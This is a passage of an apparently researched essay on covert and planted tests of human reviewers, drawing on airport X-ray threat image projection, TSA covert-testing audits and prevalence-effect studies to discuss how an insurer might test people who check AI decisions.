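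Chance may explain much of this disagreement. Even at the European airport, the screeners in the comparison had only about 2.5 covert tests each, so luck largely determined each person's record. With less data, a real but modest link would be easy to miss. The European result is the stronger evidence, although it comes from a single airport.

Buser and colleagues warn that the image score overstates the hit rate for real threats. They also do not think projected images can replace covert tests, because the images test only how well screeners read X-rays and not, for example, how well they search by hand.

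### Images that look artificial

In Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger's *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images from the European airport where they worked. They judged that 24% of the images had visible flaws, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and that 26% showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no smuggler would put it. Altogether, 34% had at least one of these problems.

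These ratings do not show how many tests screeners would recognise at work. The questions made clear that the items were fictional, and the screeners did not rate any real weapons for comparison. A screener looking for signs of editing will probably find more of them than one with a queue of passengers waiting.

The same researchers, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, later tested whether the flaws made the items easier to find (*Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, 2025). They had 83 other screeners search for threats in the 600 images, mixed with images that contained none. The screeners found an item more often if it lay at an odd angle to the other contents of the bag, but not if it seemed to pass through another object. The researchers suggest that an odd angle draws a screener's attention before she has identified the object, but she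 can notice an impossible overlap only after finding both objects.

The overall effect of odd angles was small. Screeners at the airport missed 11.7% of projected items, and Riz à Porta and colleagues estimate that they would have missed 12.8% if no item had lain at an odd angle. Odd angles also could not explain most of the catches, because only about one image in six showed an item at an odd angle and screeners caught 88% of the items.

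Simple bags distorted the scores more. The software often projected a threat onto loose things in a tray, such as a jacket or a bunch of keys, which concealed very little. When the researchers left out images with simple contents, the detection rate was about ten percentage points lower. A real smuggler can choose a cluttered bag, so a test image can be too easy even if it looks entirely genuine.

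The researchers recommend projecting more items into bags of at least medium complexity, where only 6% of images had visible flaws. Their estimates have limits. A quarter of the images in the experiment contained a threat, far more than in an airport, and all the images came from older machines that show each bag from one direction. The estimated size of the effect also depends on assumptions about how image features influence one another.

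### Who should run covert tests?

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) is responsible for screening at about 440 American airports. In 2015, the inspector general of its parent department, Homeland Security, sent undercover testers through its checkpoints. Roth (2016), the inspector general at the time, later told a Senate committee that he could publicly describe the results only as "troubling and disappointing" because the figures were secret. The tests covered both the screeners and software that helps detect threats, so some failures may not have been the screeners' fault. In June 2015, the department's secretary ordered more training for all screeners and their managers.

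TSA also ran its own covert tests, mostly through local staff at each airport. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, examined these tests twice. According to GAO's *TSA Should Ensure Testing Data Are Complete and Fully Used* (2016), TSA hired an outside contractor in 2015 to repeat the same kind of test at 40 airports. Screeners did worse on the contractor's tests, and the results differed from TSA's own at most of the airports. TSA officials concluded that the earlier pass rates had probably been too high.

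The most likely reason is that screeners recognised the testers. Officials at seven of the ten airports that GAO contacted said they had trouble finding testers the screeners did not know. One airport borrowed state and local government employees and customs staff. A smaller one used newly hired colleagues and members of the National Guard and the FBI. Even before the contractor began, some airports had detected a suspiciously high share of the test items compared with others.

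TSA then formed a team at its headquarters to run the same test scenarios as the local staff and compare the results. GAO's *TSA Improved Covert Testing but Needs to Conduct More Risk-Informed Tests* (2019) analysed about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of fiscal year 2018. In all three half-years, the headquarters team measured lower detection rates at passenger checkpoints than the local testers did. The gap exceeded TSA's limit for items in bags and for those on the body. For checked baggage, the gap was within the limit, possibly because these screeners usually don't see the person who brings the suitcase.

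GAO staff watched some of the tests. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint, which could have warned the screeners. At another, a screener said that colleagues often knew about a test because officials hid the items in the same bag every time. Screeners passed every local test that GAO watched but failed many of those run by the headquarters team.

Leaks may explain only part of the gap. The tests also varied in difficulty, because about 80 local teams bought some of the materials and built the imitation bombs themselves. Outsiders cannot judge how large the gap was because the detection rates are secret.

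Despite these problems, TSA reported the local teams' results to the White House budget office every quarter as a measure of how well screeners performed. The figures came from covert tests but shared a weakness with self-reports, because local managers were responsible for both the screeners and the tests. Starting in fiscal year 2018, TSA judged these managers partly by how closely their results matched the headquarters team's, which gave them a reason to run accurate tests instead of easy ones. The gap between the two teams' results generally narrowed in the first half of that year but remained above the limit.

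The European study may have the same problem, because the airport itself organised the covert tests that Buser and colleagues used. If screeners recognised some of the testers, the screeners' true hit rate for hidden weapons was below 79%.

### What happened to the results

Accurate test results do not by themselves improve screening. Between 2015 and September 2018, TSA's inspection office submitted nine security weaknesses found in covert tests to a new process for fixing them. TSA had not formally resolved any of them by the end of that period, and in some cases it took up to seven months to assign an office to start work.

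Testers also had to record whether a screener had missed an item because of a lack of knowledge, a lack of skill or a failure to take a procedure seriously enough. The headquarters testers whom GAO observed usually chose the same cause, and said they did so by default after ruling out the other two. An airport that based its training on these records might address the wrong problem.

TSA made little use of the results from its projected images either. GAO's 2016 report found that up to 14% of airports had sent no results to the national database in a given year. Some X-ray machines could not upload results automatically, and staff had not entered them by hand. TSA had never systematically analysed the national data for weaknesses in training. It left analysis to local managers, who used the scores to decide which screeners needed more practice.

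The latest public information does not include detection rates. GAO's *TSA Updated Screener Training to Address Risks* (2020) reports that TSA had changed its training since 2015 to address risks found in covert tests. In March 2026, CBS News' *A security warning, buried* described a newer secret audit by the inspector general, in which undercover testers again found serious weaknesses. The auditors questioned whether the technology for detecting threats in footwear was ready for a 2025 decision to let passengers keep their shoes on.

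Homeland Security restricted one key finding of this audit to 13 people, none of them in TSA's leadership. Kristi Noem, who was Homeland Security secretary until shortly before the report, had told lawmakers under oath that the department had implemented all of the audit's recommendations. The inspector general wrote on 4 March 2026 that his office had received no evidence of this. Almost five months after the audit, TSA had not submitted its required response.

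### From X-ray images to AI outputs

Planted tests are easier to create for baggage than for most AI outputs. Screeners look for a known list of forbidden items, and an expert can say with near certainty whether an image shows a gun. An insurer's software can go wrong in ways that nobody has listed, and two experts may disagree about whether a policy covers a treatment. Software also can't paste a missing policy clause into a case the way it can paste a gun into an image of a bag.

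Screening bags is also a different mental task from reviewing AI outputs. The X-ray machines in Buser and colleagues' study did not detect explosives automatically, so nothing suggested to the screener that a bag was safe. Someone who reviews an AI output starts from the system's answer, often with a convincing explanation. The airport results measure how well people find hidden objects, so they don't show how readily people overrule a machine.

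The number of planted errors needed is another obstacle. If the insurer tested its reviewers at the airport's rate of 2.9%, it would plant 580 errors a month among 20,000 decisions, or 58 for each of its ten reviewers. It could then rank the reviewers with a reliability of 0.7 after two or three months if they differed as little as the screeners did. But planted errors would outnumber real ones by almost six to one. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take 48 hours a month, and experts would have to write and confirm hundreds of new cases. Airport software avoids the need for so many new cases by combining a fixed library of images with a constant supply of different bags.

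In one respect, blind checks are easier to run at the insurer than at a passenger checkpoint. The insurer's reviewers, like hold-baggage screeners, see only what is on the screen, so the tester can give them complete invented cases, set the difficulty in advance and include control cases. The user of a coding agent is more like a cabin screener, who can compare the picture with the real bag. This user knows the project, so the tester may have to alter one step of real work and accept that the difficulty will vary from user to user.

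A manager who writes the errors planted among AI outputs, knows the reviewers and answers for their results is in much the same position as TSA's local testers. The insurer could have an outside team plant errors of the same types and difficulty in the same queue, then compare the hit rates. If reviewers caught 80% of the manager's errors and 60% of the outsiders', the insurer should look for leaks before reporting either figure. It could also adopt a rule from TSA's inspection office, which excludes results from officers it has already tested with the same item and decides on all such exclusions before testing begins.

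## How testing changes supervision, and what a good score leaves open

The errors that the invented insurer plants to test its reviewers also make errors more common in the queue. People find a larger share of what they are looking for when it turns up more often, so a team that gets many tests may catch more errors than it would without them.

### People miss more when errors are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked 12 people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-ray images. Each person searched a set of 200 pictures with tools in 50% of them, another set of 200 with tools in 10%, and a set of 2,000 with tools in 1%. They missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the pictures contained one and 30% when 1% did.

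The participants were not professionals, and a missed tool harmed nobody. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) therefore ran a similar comparison with 14 radiologists who screened women for breast cancer at a large teaching hospital. They had agreed to take part in a study but did not know which cases belonged to it. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary queue, under invented names. Each case went to one radiologist. The system revealed that a case was a test only if the radiologist tried to file an abnormal result. The planted cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. No radiologist reported recognising one.

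Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a session of about three hours. This time they knew it was a study, and half of the cases contained cancer. They missed 12% of the cancers, whereas the radiologists had missed 30% of the same cancers in their ordinary work. Of the 15 cancers missed earlier, seven were found by all six radiologists, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. The false-alarm rate was 27% in the session and 20% in ordinary work, a difference that was not statistically significant.

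The study was in effect a blind check and an announced test of the same cases. The hit rate was 70% in the blind check and 88% in the announced test, so a hospital that used only the announced test would have overestimated its radiologists' hit rate.

Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because the two settings differed in other ways. Evans and colleagues think radiologists would have been more motivated when they believed a real patient was involved, which should have narrowed the gap. But in the test session they knew that researchers would mark every answer, which could have made them more careful. The researchers could not test radiologists at a prevalence of 50% in ordinary work, because the radiologists would have noticed at once that half of their patients had cancer.

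Other researchers have found the effect in many kinds of visual search. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* cites similar results from specialists who examine cervical smears and from newly trained airport screeners. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists others from searches for driving hazards, skin lesions and letters on a screen. People in all of these studies looked for something in an image. Reading an insurance decision or a coding agent's command is a different task, so the effect could be larger or smaller there.

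The reason people miss more targets when they are rare affects what a blind check measures. Many experiments suggest that rarity mainly makes people less ready to object, so they miss more targets but also raise fewer false alarms. The mammography figures fit this explanation, since they imply that c, which is higher when people are less ready to object, was about 0.16 in ordinary work and −0.28 in the session. But they also imply that readers were worse at telling targets from non-targets in ordinary work (d′ was 1.37, compared with 1.79 in the session), although with only 50 cases of each kind that difference could be due to chance.

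Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) instead attribute missed rare targets mainly to mind wandering. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered during searches in which the target was present 10% or 50% of the time. If they are right, reviewers who see errors more often could become better at noticing them, not just more willing to object.

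### How planted errors can raise the hit rate

Evans and colleagues point out that it is usually wise to be slow to report something very rare. Signal detection theory shows how slow. A reviewer who wants to keep the total cost of her mistakes as low as possible should set her response criterion at

c = (1/d′) × ln[((1 − p)/p) × (F₁/M₁)]

p is the prevalence, F₁ is the loss from one false alarm, M₁ is the loss from one missed error, and ln is the natural logarithm. As errors become more common, (1 − p)/p falls, so c falls and the reviewer should object on weaker evidence.

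The insurer's reviewers started with a hit rate of 60%, a false-alarm rate of 5% and a prevalence of 0.5%. Their criterion of 0.70 is the best one if a missed error costs about 53 times as much as a false alarm. Suppose that they keep this view of the costs, become no better at recognising errors, and adjust perfectly as the insurer adds planted errors to the 20,000 real decisions:

| Planted errors a month | Prevalence | c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
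|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.70 | 60% | 5% |
| 50 | 0.75% | 0.48 | 68% | 7.6% |
| 205 | 1.5% | 0.11 | 80% | 14.5% |
| 580 (the airport's rate) | 3.3% | −0.31 | 90% | 26% |

d′ is about 1.90 in every row. With 205 planted errors a month, the insurer would measure a hit rate of 80% and might conclude that its reviewers had always been fairly good, but the same reviewers would catch 60% without the tests.

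Real reviewers probably adjust less than this, since they have to judge the prevalence from the errors they notice. Evans and colleagues thought the rise from 0.3% to 1% was unlikely to have affected their radiologists. At 50 planted errors a month, the distortion at the insurer may therefore be well below the eight points in the table. The distortion is harder to dismiss at the rate airports use when they project weapons into images of luggage. Riz à Porta and colleagues explain that raising the prevalence is one of the purposes of this practice.

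### When more alert reviewers are a benefit

If tests make reviewers catch more errors, that is a good reason to run them, but it doesn't make the score an accurate measure of untested work. The extra catches must also be worth the extra false alarms. When the hit rate rises from 60% to 80% in the table, reviewers wrongly reject about 95 more correct decisions for each extra error they catch. This does more harm than good if a missed error is 53 times as harmful as a false alarm. If it is 200 times as harmful, the reviewers were too reluctant to object before, and the tests have corrected this.

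The manager's reply also depends on the extra alertness carrying over to real errors. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this with students who searched for letters on a screen. In most of the experiments, students looked for a T or an O among similar shapes, and each letter appeared in a tenth of the ordinary displays. The researchers mixed 50 extra displays, all containing a target, into 150 ordinary ones and counted only the targets students found in the ordinary displays.

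The planted targets only helped students find similar targets. When every planted target was a T, for example, students found more of the ordinary Ts but no more of the ordinary Os. The likely reason is that students tended to look first at shapes resembling a T when most of the planted targets were Ts, as an eye tracker showed in another experiment.

In the last experiment, 38 of the 81 students received no feedback, so nothing distinguished the planted displays from the ordinary ones, which is very close to a blind check. These students still found more of the target used in 80% of the planted displays, but not of the target used in the other 20%. Students who received feedback found more of both.

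Becker and colleagues suspect that the students became better at searching, not just more willing to respond, because false alarms did not increase. But false alarms were so rare throughout that the researchers could not calculate d′ or c. The planted targets also raised the share of displays with a target from 20% to 40%, and an insurer could not plant that many cases in its queue.

Chen and Howe (2016) report a less encouraging result in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. They compared two ways of using the same amount of readers' time. Either two people searched each image, or one person did and spent the time saved on extra images that always contained a target. The extra images raised the prevalence of targets from 4% to 44%, and participants knew why the images had been added. In the experiment with imitation tumours, hit and false alarm rates were both higher with the extra images,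 while sensitivity (d′) was about the same. Chen and Howe had hoped to take the method to a clinical trial but advised against one. Adding test images was no clear improvement on adding a second reader, but the comparison does not show what test images would add for a reader who works alone.

Chen and Howe also summarise earlier experiments that inserted short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, into a long search for rare ones. The bursts made people more inclined to respond. They did not improve d′ in the first experiment, but did in two later ones, one with specialists who examine cervical smears and one with airport screeners. The effect wore off within a few dozen images, so a week of heavy testing each January would do little for the insurer's customers in March.

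An insurer that mainly wants to measure how well its reviewers catch errors should plant a few errors, far apart, and delay the results. To improve supervision, it should plant many errors that resemble the most harmful real ones and reveal each test immediately, as Becker and colleagues recommend. Immediate feedback also helps reviewers learn to recognise tests, so one programme is unlikely to work well for both purposes. If the insurer tests heavily, it should publish the test frequency with the hit rate.

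### An experiment with different test frequencies

An organisation can measure how much its tests affect its reviewers by randomly assigning them to different test frequencies. The insurer's ten reviewers are too few for this. If their true hit rates have a standard deviation of ten points, the average hit rates of two random groups of five will differ by six points or more about one time in three, even if the tests have no effect.

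Suppose instead that a larger insurer has 150 reviewers who each decide 2,000 cases a month. For three months, 50 get no planted errors, 50 get one in every 400 cases and 50 get one in every 35. Everyone hears the same announcement that tests are possible, and the software, workload and pay are the same in all groups.

The insurer cannot compare the groups by their scores on these tests, because one group has no scores. The following month, it could give every reviewer two new planted errors while the other tests continue as before. This would produce 100 results per group and hardly change how often the least-tested group encounters an error.

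It also needs a blind second review of real decisions, by people who do not know which group the first reviewer was in. The second reviewers have to find about 80 real errors per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the real hit rate from 60% to 80%. If 0.5% of decisions contain an error, they must read about 16,000 decisions per group, which takes more than 1,300 hours at five minutes each. Measuring false alarms takes much less work, because the log already contains every objection and an expert can check a sample of them.

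The results for the most-tested group, compared with the group that had no tests, would point to different explanations:

| Planted errors caught | Real errors caught | Correct decisions rejected | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| More | More | More | Reviewers object more readily |
| More | More | No change | Reviewers recognise errors better |
| More | No change | No change | Reviewers have learned what tests look like |
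| No change | No change | No change | Test frequency makes little difference |

There could also be a real improvement that the top row doesn't show, so the insurer should calculate d′ from the real errors in each group. If it finds that reviewers only object more readily, it could get the same result without planting hundreds of errors, by telling reviewers that it would rather have more false alarms than miss errors.

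Members of the group without tests still know that a test could come, so the group is not quite the same as an untested team. The insurer could add a fourth group and promise it a quarter with no tests. Comparing these two groups would show how much the expectation of a test matters by itself.

A small organisation could move each reviewer through all the test frequencies in random order, one quarter at a time. This would compare each reviewer only with herself, which removes differences between individuals from the comparison. The weakness is that someone who had 57 tests a month in spring may still expect that many in summer.

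### Other ways reviewers may react

When managers punish missed tests, they make a miss worse for the reviewer, which has the same effect in the formula for c as a rise in prevalence. With 50 planted errors a month, a reviewer who comes to fear misses twice as much will object as readily as if there were 200. In the extreme, she rejects everything that looks at all unusual, and her logged objections to real decisions jump.

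Reviewers can also learn to pass the tests without getting better at the job. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that baggage screeners might start searching for signs of image editing instead of weapons. At the insurer, a reviewer who notices that most tests omit a policy clause may check the clauses first and skim the amounts. The insurer can watch for this by keeping one common type of error out of its regular tests and planting it only in an occasional round. If the hit rate on the regular types climbs from 60% to 85% over two years while the rate on the occasional type stays at 60%, the reviewers have probably just learned to pass the tests.

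Reviewers may also relax after a test, believing that another won't come soon, even though random timing makes this belief false. They might instead become more alert, since participants in the coding agent experiment seemed to catch more just after a visible failure. The insurer could compare the hit rate on tests that come soon after another with the rate on the rest. At 50 tests a month, however, only about 29 of a year's 600 tests would come within 20 cases of the same reviewer's previous one, which is too few for a precise answer. If reviewers learn the results only once a quarter, they won't know they have just had a test unless they recognised it.

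Planted errors can also damage trust in software that works well, because reviewers mistake them for the software's own. If the team catches 60% of all errors, it sees 60 real ones and 30 planted ones in a month, so the software appears 1.5 times as error-prone as it would without the planted errors. At the airport's rate of testing, it would appear nearly seven times as error-prone, and reviewers might start to override correct decisions. When the insurer reveals the results, it should therefore tell reviewers how many of the errors they caught were real.

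Mistaking a real case for a test is more dangerous than the reverse. A reviewer who sees something outrageous, such as a denial of emergency surgery, may assume it is a test and not raise the alarm. Staff need a firm rule to handle a suspected test exactly like a real case and report the suspicion separately.

The effect of tests on trust in the employer is less clear. A reviewer who feels trapped may do only what the tests reward. But Becker and colleagues cite research by Catchpole and colleagues in which baggage screeners said that projected images made their work more engaging. In the same research, airports that used the images detected more threats than airports that did not. Airports that adopt the images early may differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence that the images caused the improvement. Engagement is still worth protecting, because *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback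 reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that motivated people are less likely to miss rare targets.

### Errors that are not in the test

Even a score of 95% measures only how well reviewers catch the kinds of error that somebody planted. They may do much worse on other kinds, partly because planting some kinds makes the others relatively rarer. In an experiment that Chen and Howe describe, a water bottle that appeared in 44% of images did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%, though a frequent tool did help them find a rare tool.

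The rarest types may be especially easy to miss. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* draws on millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players check luggage for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the game's 78 illegal items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted these items only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. The players may have been less familiar with the rare items, and they faced no consequences for missing them, so professionals might do better.

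Suppose the insurer's reviewers catch 90% of errors of the types it plants, but 20 of the 100 real errors each month belong to types that nobody thought of. If reviewers catch 27% of those 20, they catch about 77 of the 100 overall, but their score on the planted errors would still be 90%. A type that makes up 5% of the software's errors appears in only one decision in 4,000, so a reviewer who handles 2,000 cases a month would see it about once every two months.

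Reviewers miss some errors because no one could recognise them from the information available. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared a small AI model with several hundred people recruited online, on questions about facts, long texts, reasoning and deception. The model was right 68.9% of the time. The people were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, which is roughly three in ten of the model's errors.

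Help from the model did little to change this. Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on the questions where its confidence was lowest. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, but mainly because they adopted correct suggestions. Where the model was wrong, the improvement was not statistically significant. Splitting the question into smaller parts helped with several kinds of task but not with detecting deception. Specialists would recognise more errors in their own fields than these participants did, but they too have limits, and AI models have become more capable since.

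A blind check is likely to leave out errors that even experts cannot recognise. If two experts must confirm that each planted decision is wrong, they will discard any decision whose error neither can see. The score then covers only errors that an expert can find with enough time.

Later events can sometimes supply the answer instead. Some of the planted mammograms in the study by Evans and colleagues were taken one or two years before a woman's cancer was found, and radiologists had originally read them as normal. The researchers used such a case only if one of them could see the cancer in hindsight, so the test still excluded cancers that no one could see. An insurer could go further and plant old denials of treatments that later proved necessary, including denials that looked reasonable at the time. It should report results for those that looked reasonable separately, because a low score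 on them would show the limits of human review with the information in the file, and it would be unfair to blame the reviewers.

A third kind of harm builds up over many cases, none of which is wrong on its own. If the software denies 12% of borderline claims from one region and 10% of equally strong borderline claims from everywhere else, and that region files 1,000 such claims a month, about 20 customers a month lose money because of where they live. But an expert could defend every denial, so nobody can plant one of them as an error. If ten reviewers share these claims, each sees about 12 denials a month where ten would be fair, and chance alone moves that number by about three in either direction.

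The insurer would have to test whoever watches the totals. For example, a tester could change the regional denial rates in a copy of the monthly statistics and see whether the analysts ask about them. The tester would have to correct the figures before anyone used them for a decision.

### Noticing an error and preventing the harm

A blind check usually ends when the reviewer objects, but the objection helps the customer only if it changes the outcome. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 errors in a month and a later department reinstates 20 of the rejected decisions, only 60 customers benefit, though the hit rate is still 80%. Similarly, covert tests of American airport security revealed weaknesses that the agency responsible then left unresolved for years.

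Listing what supervisors need helps show which parts of the job a planted error tests. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises four conditions that Sterz and colleagues (2024) argued a person must meet to oversee an AI system effectively. Causal power means having the means to intervene. Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise and reduce a risk. Self-control means being in charge of one's own actions, and not exhausted or drunk, for instance. Fitting intentions are the motivation to do the job properly.

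| Condition | What a planted error tests | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Whether the reviewer can reject a case | Whether the rejection lasts, and whether she can stop the whole system |
| Epistemic access | Whether she recognises this type of error | Other types of error and patterns across many cases |
| Self-control | Whether she is alert when the test comes | Her condition on shifts or in emergencies without tests |
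| Fitting intentions | Whether she bothers to check when a test is possible | Whether she objects when it could cost her something |

A reviewer who catches an error knew enough, was alert enough and was willing to object on that occasion, but a miss doesn't show which of these was lacking. To narrow it down, the insurer could show reviewers their missed errors a second time, mixed with correct decisions and without time pressure. If a reviewer now finds an error, she had the knowledge, and the cause of the miss was more likely her attention, workload or reluctance to object. If she still cannot find it, she needs training or better information. The seven escaped cancers that all six radiologists found in the later session suggest that the hospital's problem with those cases was not a lack of knowledge.

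Motivation is the hardest of the four to judge from a score, because doing the right thing is easier in a test. Rejecting a planted denial takes the reviewer a few minutes, while rejecting a real one might mean an argument with a manager who wants the month's figures to look good. Motivation can also fade. Faas and colleagues gave experts 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for a large number of student answers. Many tried to check every answer and found this both ineffective and frustrating. A reviewer's hit rate in the first month of such a job may be a poor guide to her performance in the third year.

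The insurer can extend the check to test more of the reviewer's power to change the outcome. After the reviewer objects, the tester could let the planted case continue through the later departments and stop it just before the letter goes out, to see whether those departments kept the corrected decision. The tester would have to warn somebody in each department first.

A single planted error also never warrants the most drastic intervention, switching the software off. Suppose an update makes the software deny every claim for a certain drug. Ten reviewers could each overturn the three or four such denials they see and score perfectly without anyone realising that the fault was general. To test for this, the insurer could plant the same error in several reviewers' queues on one morning, with someone on call to reveal the test. It would record how long it takes someone to report a pattern, who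 receives the report and whether that person has the authority to stop the system.
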